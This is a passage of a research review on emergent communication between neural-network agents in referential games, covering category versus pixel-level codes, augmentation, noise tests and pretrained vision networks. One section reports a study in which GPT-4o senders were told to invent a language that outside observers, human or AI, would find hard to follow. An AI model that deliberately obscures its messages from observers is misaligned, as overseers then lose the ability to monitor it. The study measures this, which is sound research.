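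On the shapes, the referential agents were about twice as successful as the reconstruction agents at finding the target, but their messages grouped the images much less coherently. The variance among images that shared a message was 18% lower than under random assignment for the referential agents and 48% lower for the reconstruction agents. On the digits, the reconstruction agents were better at both finding the target and grouping the images. Their messages also indicated the digit almost perfectly, although the agents never received a label. The ordinary referential agents' messages indicated it much less reliably.

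This supports the predicted difference between the games, but the referential codes were not arbitrary, since their variance was below the random level in every condition. This may be because the agents received the images through an encoder that the researchers had trained on reconstruction and kept fixed. Such an encoder tends to place similar images near each other, and a network that turns its output into messages will often give nearby images the same message, even without a reward for doing so.

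The referential agents also used far fewer messages than is optimal in theory, and Ben Zion and colleagues leave this gap to future work. On the shapes, even 252 equally frequent messages would allow an ideal receiver to win about 92% of rounds, but the agents won only 62%. A theorem about optimal codes explains why training *can* end in an arbitrary code, but other factors must also have influenced agents this far from the optimum.

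Reconstruction also has a weakness, because the message never has to rule out a particular alternative. Denamganaï tested this on a system in which one language model describes another model's internal vector in English and a third model rebuilds the vector from that description. The description matched its own vector better than descriptions of other vectors did in all 320 comparisons. When the rival description differed only by one false claim, the original matched better in just 60.2% of 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. A code can therefore identify its target among random alternatives and still omit or garble details that matter.

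### Which features do networks learn first?

When two codes earn the same reward, which one the agents adopt depends on how their networks learn. Most of the evidence on this comes from single networks trained to classify labelled inputs, so applying it to two agents that invent a code is an inference.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks' representations favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. This order matched how easily a linear readout could recover each feature from the untrained network. In another experiment, which used strings of 32 binary digits, one feature required only a weighted sum of the inputs and the other a more complex combination. The networks relied on the easier feature when it predicted the label 80% of the time, even though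 the harder one did so 90% of the time.

Hermann and Lampinen also found that separately trained networks resembled each other more when they had learned an easy feature. The similarity between two networks was 0.62 if both had learned shape and 0.41 if both had learned texture, the harder feature. This may matter a lot in a referential game, because the sender and receiver share no weights but have to settle on the same feature.

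*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) makes the idea of an easy feature more precise by distinguishing a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). In the paper's artificial data, one feature predicted the label 90% of the time. Another was right 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong, and the networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. This bias grew with the depth of the network and was nearly absent in linear networks. Making an object larger in an image had a similar effect to strengthening its signal. In the original referential game, a comparison rule and a naming code are equally predictive, since both always win, so which one the agents learn depends on availability.

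Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) also give direct evidence on the order of learning in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*. They trained a small network to tell photographs of cotton from photographs of lace. An image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The amplitudes reflect how pairs of pixels vary together, while the phases contain the information about edges. The researchers tested the network on normal images and on images whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. Early in training, the network did about equally well on both, so it was relying on amplitudes alone. Later it did worse on the swapped images than on the normal ones, which shows that it had started to use the phases.

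*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) describes learning as a trade-off between how simple a rule is and how accurate its predictions are. According to the theory, networks given more data switch from simple shortcuts to complex features only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity. If agents already win every round with a simple rule for comparing images, more complex features can't make them more accurate.

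Experiments with communicating agents suggest the same. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) reports that when the receiver already has some of the information it needs, successful senders transmit little more than the rest. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025), however, found a correlation of 0.57 between success and the amount of information in the messages, but no strict tendency to minimise information. Lazaridou and colleagues' informed sender didn't strictly minimise either, since it used as many as 58 symbols where two would have been enough.

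### What would count against this explanation?

It seems doubtful that agents ignore categories simply because categories are hard to extract. Bouchacourt and Baroni's results hardly changed even when the agents instead received VGG's class probabilities, which make categories easily available.

Naming could still be harder to learn. With 463 concepts, each concept is the target in only about one round in 463, whereas agents get feedback on a comparison rule in every round. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, raises the possibility that networks' apparent preference for simple features is really a preference for frequent patterns. Either preference would favour a comparison rule here. Training agents on very few concepts, so that each comes up often, could help separate the two. If the agents still ignored the categories, rarity could not be the reason.

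The above-chance purity scores and the 72% success with different images are also evidence against purely arbitrary codes, since a hashing code unrelated to categories would produce neither result. But a comparison rule could produce both if the quantity it compares happens to differ between categories, so some low-level codes remain possible.

A more direct test of the comparison rule would keep the target fixed and change only the distractor. A sender that compares the two images would often change its symbol, but one that names or hashes the target would not. Bouchacourt and Baroni's swap changed both images, so it can't distinguish the three kinds of code.

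A network may learn a complex feature even if its predictions appear to ignore it. In a well-known 2020 test, each input joined an image of a digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and either half was enough to predict the label. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the test and reports that networks generally do learn from the photograph too, as can be seen in the top-ranked components of what they learned.

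Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found a related effect in networks that had to report an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs. The networks learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in their internal vectors. The bias appeared in many types of network, though the architecture and training method could shift or reverse it. RSA scores compare such vectors, so this bias is a reason to interpret them with caution. An agent could have a low RSA score with its input because an easy feature dominates its representation, and still use category-level information when it chooses a symbol.

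## Does the result hold when agents learn to see from raw pixels?

Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents received their photographs through VGG, so category-level information was available to them from the start. Agents that learn from raw pixels start with untrained vision networks, which the reward from the game has to train along with the code. These networks might learn to recognise objects because doing so helps the agents win, or they might never learn to because the game doesn't require it. Experiments have produced both outcomes, depending largely on whether the sender and receiver see identical pixels.

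### Four games with coloured shapes

In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) trained agents on computer-generated scenes of a single object, which had one of five shapes (box, sphere, cylinder, capsule or ellipsoid) and one of eight colours. The object's position and the floor's colour varied. The sender saw only the target and could use several symbols in a message.

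The team ran four versions of the game. In games C and D, the target object was in a different place in the receiver's picture than in the sender's. Game D also used only five of the colours, to match the number of shapes. Guessing wins 5% of rounds in game A and 50% in the others.

| Game | Distractors | Object's position | Colours, shapes | Distinct messages | Success on new scenes (%) | What the messages carried |
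|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | same for both agents | 8, 5 | 1,068 | 93.6 | position |
| B | 1 | same for both agents | 8, 5 | 13 | 93.4 | unclear |
| C | 1 | different | 8, 5 | 8 | 85.7 | mainly colour |
| D | 1 | different | 5, 5 | 5 | 89.9 | colour |

In game A, the start of a message gave the object's horizontal position and the end gave its vertical position. People playing such games often do the same, but position has nothing to do with what the object is. The researchers simulated a receiver that knew certain attributes of the target and guessed among the candidates that matched. In game A, this receiver won 69.3% of rounds when it knew the position to within a third of the range in each direction, and 92.1% when it also knew the shape. The agents' messages must therefore have contained either a more precise position or something else, such as shape.

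When the number of distractors was cut from 19 to one, the agents succeeded just as often but used only 13 different messages instead of 1,068, and the researchers could not match those 13 to attributes of the objects. In game B, a receiver that knew only the target's colour would have won 93.2% of rounds, almost exactly the agents' own success rate, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the agents had a code for colours or one that nobody can interpret.

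Moving the object in the receiver's picture made its absolute position useless, and the agents switched to colour. Colour was slightly more useful than shape in game C, because eight colours divide the scenes more finely than five shapes. Game D removed this advantage, but the agents still sorted the objects perfectly by colour and ignored shape. This matches the preference for colour over shape that Hermann and Lampinen found in single networks. A receiver that knew both colour and shape would have won 98.5% of rounds in game D, so the agents would have earned more reward with a code that conveyed both.

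The sender's vision network held more information than the messages. In game D, the messages did not use the object's position, but a simple classifier could read it from the network's output with 89.4% accuracy. Lazaridou and colleagues also warn that the codes were unstable and that in some runs the agents never learned to communicate. They did not test the agents on noise, and their scenes had far less variety than real objects.

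### Two untrained networks and a million photographs

Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, moved to photographs and added the noise test. They trained agents on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures from 1,000 categories. The sender saw only the target and sent one of 2,048 symbols. The researchers chose more than twice as many symbols as categories so that the vocabulary size would not indicate the number of categories. The receiver had to find the target among 128 candidates, so random guessing would succeed in about 0.8% of rounds.

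Each agent processed the pictures with a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that started from random weights. During training, the sender sent a weighted blend of symbols instead of a single one. This blend changes smoothly with the sender's weights, so corrections could pass from the receiver back through the message to the sender. In testing, the sender sent only its highest-scoring symbol.

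The study varied two things:

- **Data augmentation.** In half of the conditions, the program randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred every picture during training, separately for each agent. Both agents saw the same target, but not the same pixels. The researchers expected this to make low-level codes harder to use. Unlike the different-image game, it needs no category labels.
- **Sharing.** The agents either had separate vision networks or used a single one with the same weights.

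The test used three kinds of unaltered pictures. The first were about 50,000 new photographs from the training categories. The second came from 80 categories absent from training, such as eucalyptus, yellowtail and drawer. The third were 49,152 pictures of noise, with every pixel value drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. Because this noise consisted of pixels, it passed through the vision networks, whereas in 2018 the noise vectors apparently went straight to the agents' own layers.

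| Training | Vision networks | New photographs (%) | New categories (%) | Pixel noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no augmentation | separate | 91.2 | 90.8 | 43.4 |
| no augmentation | shared | 92.8 | 92.7 | 84.7 |
| augmentation | separate | 81.5 | 72.0 | 0.8 |
| augmentation | shared | 82.2 | 73.7 | 0.8 |

The 2018 result holds for agents that learn to see from scratch, provided that they train on identical pictures. Agents that shared a network did nearly as well on noise as on photographs when choosing among 128 candidates instead of two. When the training pictures were augmented, success on noise fell exactly to chance.

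Sharing a network made almost no difference on photographs but nearly doubled the unaugmented agents' success on noise. One likely reason is that a shared network always turns the same picture into the same vector, even if the picture is unlike anything in training, whereas training makes separate networks agree only on photographs. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers trained each unaugmented pair only once. They repeated only the augmented condition with separate networks, where five runs scored between 81.1 and 81.6% on new photographs and at most 1.0% on noise.

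### Why did the better score go with the worse code?

Augmentation cost the agents about ten points on new photographs. Someone comparing designs by success alone would have dropped it.

Without augmentation, both agents see the same pixels, so any reproducible property of the pixels can serve as a label. Dessì and colleagues guess that the agents use particular intensity levels. Such a code can spread the pictures evenly over the symbols regardless of what the pictures show, and Ben Zion and colleagues proved that an even spread is enough for an optimal code in this game. Without augmentation, agents with a shared network won 92.8% of the time, close to the 93.9% they would have reached with perfect names for 1,000 categories.

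Augmentation changes the exact pixel intensities, so the agents have to rely on properties that survive cropping, recolouring and blurring. Two photographs of similar scenes share many such properties, so they are more likely to get the same symbol. When they do, the receiver has to guess between them.

The test also favoured the unaugmented agents because its pictures were unaltered. In a repeat of the test with pictures altered separately for the sender and receiver, the unaugmented agents' success rate fell to 1.9% with separate networks and 0.9% with a shared one, while the augmented agents still won 65.6% and 64.4% of games. Outside the laboratory, two agents will rarely have identical views of an object, so this second test is arguably closer to the intended use.

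The unaugmented agents lost less than half a point on new categories. A loss this small would be expected from a hashing code, which should work as well on a eucalyptus as on a familiar tree, so it is not the evidence of excellent generalisation that it would normally be. The augmented agents lost about nine points, as one would expect if their symbols depended partly on what the training pictures showed.

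The change on noise seems to come from augmentation, not the large number of distractors. When the researchers trained agents with augmentation and a single distractor, then tested them with 127 distractors, success on photographs dropped to 7.3%, but success on noise was still only 0.9%.

### A puzzle about the older design

Dessì and colleagues also trained the "informed" sender from the original experiments, which sees the distractors as well as the target. They gave it a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet pictures. Without augmentation, these agents won 31.2% of rounds on new photographs and were at chance on noise, whereas Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents had succeeded on noise with the same type of sender.

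The researchers leave this open. Their game had 127 distractors instead of one, which makes comparing pictures much harder. How the noise reaches the agents may also matter, because a vision network trained on objects might turn all noise pictures into nearly the same vector, leaving the agents no differences to communicate. *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023) reports that other agents with pretrained vision networks also performed at chance on noise pictures.

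A similar explanation could apply to the augmented agents. Blurring removes most of the differences between two pictures of pixel noise, so agents that have learned to cope with blur may barely be able to tell such pictures apart. Their failure on noise shows that they do not depend on fine pixel detail, but not that they recognise objects, so Dessì and colleagues then compared the symbols with ImageNet's category labels.

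### Do the symbols match the categories?

Their main measure was normalised mutual information. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, explain mutual information as the amount of information one saves in transmitting one set of labels if the recipient already knows another. Here it is the reduction in uncertainty about a picture's category from knowing its symbol. Dessì and colleagues divide it by the average entropy of the two sets of labels:

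nMI = (*H*(*C*) − *H*(*C*|*S*)) / ½(*H*(*C*) + *H*(*S*))

where *C* is the category and *S* the symbol. The entropy *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* measures uncertainty in bits, and *H*(*C*|*S*) is the uncertainty about the category that remains once the symbol is known.

For two pictures of dogs and two of cars, the score is 1 if the sender uses one symbol for the dogs and another for the cars, and 0 if each symbol covers one dog and one car. But if every picture gets its own symbol, the score is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, even if the sender chose the symbols arbitrarily. Like purity, the measure rewards having many groups.

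The second measure uses WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy in which "dog" falls under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal". For every pair of pictures with the same symbol, the researchers computed how close their categories are in this hierarchy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the results. A symbol used for cats and dogs scores higher than one used for cats and skyscrapers.

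The table gives both measures for the new photographs from the training categories. "None" means the score did not differ significantly from chance. The last row is a comparison with SimCLR, which learns visual features without labels by training a network to produce similar vectors for two altered versions of the same picture. The researchers sorted those vectors into 2,048 clusters and treated each cluster as a symbol.

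| Training | Vision networks | Symbols used | nMI | WordNet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no augmentation | separate | 2,044 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| no augmentation | shared | 2,048 | none | none |
| augmentation | separate | 2,042 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| augmentation | shared | 2,046 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| SimCLR clusters | – | 2,035 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

The unaugmented agents with a shared network are the clearest case of agents succeeding without naming object categories. They scored highest on photographs, but the researchers found no significant link between the agents' symbols and the categories.

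The unaugmented agents' symbols were significantly linked to the categories when the agents had separate networks, but these agents also won 43.4% of rounds on noise, more than 50 times the chance rate. A code can therefore carry category-level information and still work on noise.

The link is weak, however. scikit-learn's *Adjustment for chance in clustering performance evaluation*, part of the documentation for a machine-learning library, warns that random labels can score well above zero on normalised mutual information. Here, randomly assigning 2,044 equally frequent symbols to 50,000 pictures, 50 from each of 1,000 categories, would give an expected score of about 0.51, or slightly less if some symbols were more frequent than others. The researchers' significance test allows for this by comparing each score with those of shuffled symbols. But 0.50 can be only slightly above chance, and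 it may reflect only low-level features that happen to differ between categories.

By the same calculation, the score would be 0.95 if every category had two symbols of its own. The augmented agents' 0.58 is much closer to the score for random symbols than to 0.95, though their WordNet similarity is more than twice that of the unaugmented agents. The augmented agents also nearly match the SimCLR clusters, which is impressive because their symbols are only a by-product of playing the game.

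### What the vision networks learned

Augmentation makes a much larger difference to the agents' vision networks. The researchers froze the sender's network and trained a linear classifier to name the ImageNet category from its output. The classifier correctly labelled less than 5% of pictures using the unaugmented agents' networks, compared with 59.0% (separate) and 60.2% (shared) using the augmented ones. It reached 60.6% with SimCLR's features, and a network trained directly on the labels reached 76.5%. So although the unaugmented agents won more than 90% of rounds, their networks had learned very little about objects that a linear classifier could use.

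In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, Mihai and Hare (2021) found a similar trade-off with a different design. Their agents learned from small photographs of ten kinds of object. The sender's messages had up to five symbols, and the receiver had to pick out the target from among 127 distractors. The researchers counted how many of the receiver's five highest-ranked candidates showed the same kind of object as the target. A code unrelated to the objects would score about 1.4 (the target plus an average of 0.4 among four random pictures), and a receiver that always ranked pictures of the right kind first would score 5.

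Agents whose vision networks were trained in the game won 94% of rounds and scored 1.5, barely above that floor. When the researchers cropped and recoloured the pictures separately for each agent, success fell to 72% and the score rose to 2.0. Adding random noise to the sender's picture changed neither figure noticeably. Mihai and Hare point out that when only the sender's picture is altered, the sender may learn to undo the change. Their comparison shows that a difference between the two agents' pictures isn't always enough to raise the score, but it doesn't settle whether the type of alteration or altering both pictures matters more.

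### Birds on branches

Dessì and colleagues also took the nine symbols that the augmented sender with its own vision network used most, and looked at random photographs for which it had used each one. One symbol covered birds on branches, another dogs indoors, and others objects glowing in the dark and man-made things with simple flat shapes. Some groups overlapped, with one symbol for living things in grass and another that seemed to be for mammals in grass.

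These groups make sense to a person, but no single English word names them, and they do not match ImageNet's categories. Several combine an object with its surroundings. This works in the game because a branch or a lawn helps to identify a picture just as well as the animal does, and is often still recognisable after cropping and recolouring. Augmentation therefore made the agents rely less on pixel detail, but it did not make them separate objects from backgrounds.

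Such symbols are useful for unfamiliar objects. When pictures from the 80 new categories showed birds in trees, glowing objects or flat artefacts, the sender used the same symbols for them, which helps explain how the agents still won more than 70% of rounds with the new categories. It is harder to judge how typical the nine symbols are. The most frequent symbol covered 135 of the roughly 50,000 test photographs, so the nine together cover at most 2.4%.

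## How much depends on the vision network the agents start with?

Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents received every photograph through VGG, a network trained to recognise objects, yet in the same-image game their own representations drifted away from VGG's arrangement of the pictures. A good vision network evidently does not guarantee a code about objects. The network determines what information the agents get and how easily they can extract it, while the game determines which of that information earns a reward. One can separate the two influences by keeping the game the same and changing the network.

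### One game with three networks

Mihai and Hare tested this in their game with 128 small photographs, using three versions of the VGG network. The pretrained version had learned to classify ImageNet pictures and stayed fixed during the game. The random version kept its random starting weights throughout, while the third also started from random weights but learned during the game. The category score in the table is again the number of pictures of the target's kind among the receiver's top five candidates. It ranges from about 1.4 for a code unrelated to the objects to 5 for a perfect match.

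| Vision network | Success, identical pictures (%) | Category score | Success, pictures altered separately (%) | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pretrained, fixed | 90 | 1.86 | 48 | 2.14 |
| random, fixed | 93 | 1.69 | 42 | 1.68 |
| trained in the game | 94 | 1.50 | 72 | 2.00 |

With identical pictures, the pretrained network gave the most category-level information and the lowest success rate. But 1.86 is much closer to 1.4 than to 5, so most of what the network had learned about objects apparently did not affect the receiver's choices. The photographs were much smaller than ImageNet's, so the network may have recognised less in them than usual.

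The random network scored higher than the one trained in the game. An untrained network still tends to give similar vectors to pictures with similar colours and layouts, and pictures of ships, for example, often share a blue background. Training on identical pictures seems to have weakened this accidental link between vectors and categories.

The starting weights mattered most when they were fixed. When the two agents saw separately altered pictures, the trainable network almost caught up with the pretrained one. The random network's score did not rise, but its agents may have improved slightly, because the target itself now appeared in their top five in only 85% of rounds.

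### Networks that emphasise colour, size or shape

Mihai and Hare varied how much a network had learned about objects. In *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) varied which objects a network represented as similar, while keeping its object recognition almost perfect.

They used computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. Four colours, four sizes and four shapes define 64 kinds of object, such as "tiny red cube", and the colours of the floor and walls vary independently. Small convolutional networks first learned to classify the 64 kinds. Normally the training target for a picture puts a weight of 1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest. The researchers mixed this target, *y*₀, with a second one, *y*ᵣ, that spreads its weight evenly over the other classes with the same colour, size or shape:

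*y* = σ*y*ᵣ + (1 − σ)*y*₀

With σ = 0.6 and an emphasis on colour, the target for a tiny red cylinder puts a weight of 0.4 on the correct class and 0.04 on each of the other 15 red objects. The network still learns to identify the cylinder but also learns that it resembles the other red objects. The team made networks that emphasised one attribute or all three, plus a default network with the normal target. All of them classified more than 97% of the test pictures correctly.

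In the game, both agents used the same kind of network with fixed weights. The sender had 64 messages, enough for a different one per object, and the receiver chose among three candidates. The agents might see different pictures of the target object, perhaps with different walls, so a code for walls would have been useless. The table gives RSA scores comparing each network's similarities with those defined by each attribute, followed by the success rates over 20 runs.

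| Network emphasises | RSA, colour | RSA, size | RSA, shape | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (default) | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 95.9 |
| colour | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 92.9 |
| size | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 91.4 |
| shape | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 93.9 |
| all three | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 96.8 |

The default network already favoured colour strongly, although colour, size and shape were equally important for classifying the objects. Ohmer and colleagues suspect this is because the input consists of separate values for red, green and blue, which makes colour directly available.

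To find out what the messages conveyed, they calculated

*E* = 1 − *H*(*A*|*M*) / *H*(*A*)

where *A* is an attribute such as colour, *M* the message and *H* the entropy. The result is the share of the uncertainty about the attribute that the message removes. It averaged 0.868 for attributes that the agents' networks emphasised and 0.468 for the others. Agents with the default network communicated mainly about colour, as did the agents of Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues in their games with coloured shapes.

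Despite these differences, agents that favoured colour and agents that favoured shape had success rates only one percentage point apart. None of the codes conveyed just one attribute, however. A receiver that knew only the target's colour would win about 78% of rounds, well below any pair's success rate.

The sender's network had more influence than the receiver's. When only the sender had an emphasis and the receiver kept the default network, the information in the messages differed by an average of 0.103 from the case where both agents had the emphasis. When only the receiver had it, the difference was 0.194. This makes sense because the receiver can use only the distinctions that the sender puts into its messages.

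These experiments show that a fixed vision network can steer agents towards one object attribute over another, but not that it can steer them towards features unrelated to the object, because such features were unhelpful in the game and the researchers did not run a noise test.

### When the game changes the network

Ohmer and colleagues then let the vision networks learn during the game while continuing their classification task. Before the game, the RSA score comparing the default network's similarities with those defined by all three attributes together was 0.439. It rose to an average of 0.518 in receivers that learned a fixed code from a trained sender, and 0.543 in receivers that developed a code with their partner. Senders with the default network improved slightly more.

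The score also depended on the partner's network. Across these set-ups, it was 0.525 when both agents had the default network and rose to 0.558 when the partner's network instead emphasised shape, which the default network represented worst. The code apparently let agents learn a distinction that their own network had represented poorly.

A control experiment suggests why this result seems to conflict with the drift that Bouchacourt and Baroni found. Without the classification task, agents still learned to represent the attribute that the messages favoured, but the overall score no longer improved. The agents distinguished fewer objects in the game than in the classification task, so the game alone gave them less reason to represent every attribute. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents also had no second task, and their reward did not ensure that they preserved the categories in VGG's vectors.

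### From the network's output to the agent's input

The input agents receive depends on both the vision network and how its output is passed to them. In *Influence of image encoders and image features transformations in emergent communication*, Vanderplaetse, Dupont and Siebert compared two networks trained on ImageNet, the 18-layer ResNet-18 and the 50-layer ResNet-50, and varied how their output reached the agents. One method averaged each feature over all positions in the picture, which keeps what the network detected but discards much of the information about where it was. Another flattened the features into a list of the values at every position. A third also flattened them, but set the starting weights of the agents' next layer so that each of its neurons received a single value.

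The pictures showed two simple shapes in a certain spatial relation, such as one above the other, and the receiver had 20 candidates.

| Vision network | Averaged (%) | Flattened (%) | Flattened, special starting weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.5 | 33.9 | 61.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.6 | 30.5 | 60.9 |

The larger network nearly tripled success with averaged features but did slightly worse than the smaller one with flattened features. The researchers note that their results conflict with Mihai and Hare's *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (2019), an earlier version of the study with three networks, and suggest that the best way to process pictures depends on the set-up. The exact ranking may not be reliable. In Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*,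 ResNet-18 with the special starting weights reached only 27.4% on the same kind of pictures.

The later paper also looks for patterns of symbols that always accompany a given property. With averaged features, some patterns indicated particular shapes or whether the shapes were filled, but none indicated the spatial relation, which the averaging had largely removed.

The researchers also trained agents on photographs cropped to show one of nine kinds of object, including cats, pizzas and wheels. These agents won about 95% of rounds whichever method prepared the features. But pictures with similar labels did not generally receive similar messages, even though the agents saw them through a network designed for recognising objects. The correlation between the number of labelled attributes that differed between two pictures and the number of symbols that differed between their messages was close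 to zero. This does not rule out category-level information, because an arbitrary name for each kind of object could also produce a low correlation.

### Can different networks share a code?

If a code relied on quirks of one vision network, an agent with a different network should struggle to use it. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues tested this in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* with seven fixed networks. Four were convolutional networks, including a VGG and two ResNets, and three were transformers, which relate all parts of a picture to each other. Six had learned from labelled pictures, and the seventh, DINO, had learned without labels.

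Only small layers on top of these networks learned to communicate. The sender saw the target and sent 16 or 64 continuous numbers instead of a symbol, and the receiver compared them with its own vectors for 64 candidate pictures. Both agents saw identical pictures. The researchers trained pairs with the same network, pairs with different networks, and a population in which every sender played with every receiver. The table gives the results for messages of 64 numbers.

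| Agents | New ImageNet pictures (%) | New categories (%) | Candidates all from one category (%) | Celebrity faces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same network | 98.6 | 94.8 | 47.4 | 98.1 |
| different networks | 99.2 | 82.2 | 48.6 | 48.1 |
| population | 98.2 | 72.2 | 36.5 | 38.3 |
| guessing | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

Agents with different vision networks could share a code. The similarity of two networks' picture representations, measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), did not correlate significantly with how well or how quickly they learned to communicate. Senders trained together in a population came to use very similar messages for the same picture. When senders came from separately trained pairs, their messages for the same picture differed about as much as one population's messages for different pictures.

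These codes contained more than category names. Agents that perfectly named each image's category, out of ImageNet's 1,000, would win about 96.9% of rounds with 64 random candidates, slightly less than these agents achieved. When all the candidates came from one category, its name couldn't help identify the right image, but the agents still won more than ten times as often as they would have by guessing.

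On celebrity faces, pairs of agents with the same vision network did twice as well as pairs with different ones. Mahaut and colleagues conjecture that different networks are less likely to settle on low-level features that help distinguish such similar pictures. But both kinds of pair did equally well at telling apart ImageNet pictures in the same category, which also requires fine detail. Training on ImageNet may instead align different networks less well for unfamiliar pictures. With only 16 numbers per message, mixed pairs did do worse within a category (31.0% against 47.2%), but their results varied widely.

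### Black dogs on white backgrounds

The researchers interpret these agents' failure on pixel noise as evidence that the messages were not just about low-level features, though the agents may have failed because their pretrained networks made all noise pictures look alike. The agents coped much better with changes in colour than with blurring. This counts against a code based only on colour, but blurring removes both fine texture and the outlines that help a network recognise objects, so the result doesn't show which of these the agents needed.

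Mahaut and colleagues analysed the messages with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each message from a small number of active features. They gave it 1,024 possible features and examined the pictures whose messages came closest to each one. For a VGG sender paired with a transformer receiver, one feature grouped black dogs of various breeds on white backgrounds, including a drawing, and another grouped aeroplanes.

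The dog feature looks less like a concept when applied to other kinds of pictures. In a collection of photographs of places, its closest matches included people in black clothes and killer whales, mostly against white backgrounds, but no dogs. The researchers acknowledge that such features might combine properties like foreground and background colour. The aeroplane feature still picked out aeroplanes. These are selected examples, but they show that a feature can match a category in one set of pictures and fail to match it in another.

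Altering each agent's picture separately, which had been very useful for networks trained from scratch, did not help pretrained ones. When both agents had the same pretrained network, it reduced success from 98.6% to 90.2% on ImageNet and from 94.8% to 61.2% on new categories. Mahaut and colleagues suggest that the pretrained networks already filtered out many low-level details, and that the small trainable layers had little capacity to adapt.

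The messages were continuous, which limits the comparison with earlier games. When the researchers restricted senders to one of 256 symbols, success fell to 78.2% for pairs with the same network and 62.4% for the population. Adding CLIP, a vision network trained to match pictures with their captions, to the continuous game made no noticeable difference.

### Games between vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text, can play a referential game without further training. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) gave such models ten pictures and told the sender to invent a language that an outside observer would find hard to understand.

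When a GPT-4o sender described everyday photographs, a GPT-4o receiver won 97% of rounds if it had the sender's dictionary and 60% if it had to invent its own. An outside GPT-4o model that had not been told the sender was using a special language won 48%, compared with 10% by guessing. The team also asked 15 people to match GPT-4o's descriptions to pictures of invented flags. They chose correctly 85% of the time when the descriptions were in ordinary language, but only 31% when the sender was trying to be obscure. An outside GPT-4o model was correct 97% and 53% of the time, respectively.

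These figures measure how well outsiders follow the messages, not which image features the messages depend on. The study's other measures, description length and the share of new words, do not test that either. An obscure message can still describe something ordinary. For example, GPT-4o used "Plo Rond Cen" for a flag with yellow ovals in the centre of a light-blue background.

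## Which changes to the game make agents signal categories?

To be useful to the agents, a feature of the target must be the same in both agents' pictures of the target and must tend to differ between the target and the distractors. The different-image game of Lazaridou and colleagues and the separate cropping and recolouring of Dessì and colleagues change which features the two agents' pictures share. The choice of distractors changes which features distinguish the target. Bernard, Mickus and Takamura (2024) compared both kinds of change in *The Emergence of High-Level Semantics in a Signaling Game*, using the same pictures and agent design.

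### One game in three environments

The researchers generated pictures of a single object on a grey background. The object has five features with two possible values each: shape (cube or sphere), size (small or large), colour (red or blue), vertical position (top or bottom) and horizontal position (left or right). Two pictures belong to the same category if they match on all five features, so there are 2⁵ = 32 categories. Pictures within a category still differ in the shade of the background, the lighting, the object's orientation, and its exact colour and position.

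The agents trained on 22 of the categories, and the tests also used the other ten. In an earlier study, two of the researchers had divided the categories so that agents could win every training round while ignoring one feature, and the agents did ignore it to some extent. The new division was meant to prevent this.

The sender sees one picture and sends a sequence of symbols from a vocabulary of 16. The receiver chooses between the target and one distractor. The three environments differ only in how the program picks these two candidates.

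| Environment | Receiver's target | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| direct signal | another picture of the same category | from a different category |
| indirect signal | the sender's own picture | from a different category |
| no signal | the sender's own picture | from any category |

Agents can use the shade of the background to pick out the target in the second environment, but not in the first, where the shade differs between the two agents' pictures. The original same-image game was like the second environment in that the target and distractor always showed different concepts, although its sender also saw the distractor. Bouchacourt and Baroni had found that agents in that game relied on low-level features, and Bernard and colleagues expected the same in their second environment.

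### Is a message about the picture or its category?

The success rate in training can't answer this for the second and third environments, where both kinds of message win. The researchers therefore gave the trained receivers other pairs of candidates. Let *O* be the picture the sender saw, *S* another picture of the same category, *D* a picture from a different category, and *m* the sender's message about *O*. The first measure is

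abstractness = 2 · *p*(*S* | *O*, *S*, *m*)

where *p* is the probability that the receiver gives to *S* when the candidates are *O* and *S*. If the message contains details of *O* that the receiver can use, the receiver picks *O* and abstractness is close to 0. If the receiver can't tell which of the two pictures the message is about, *p* is 0.5 and abstractness is 1. The second measure is

category communication efficiency = *p*(*S* | *S*, *D*, *m*)

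Here *O* is not among the candidates, so the receiver has to match a message about *O* to a different picture of the same category. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

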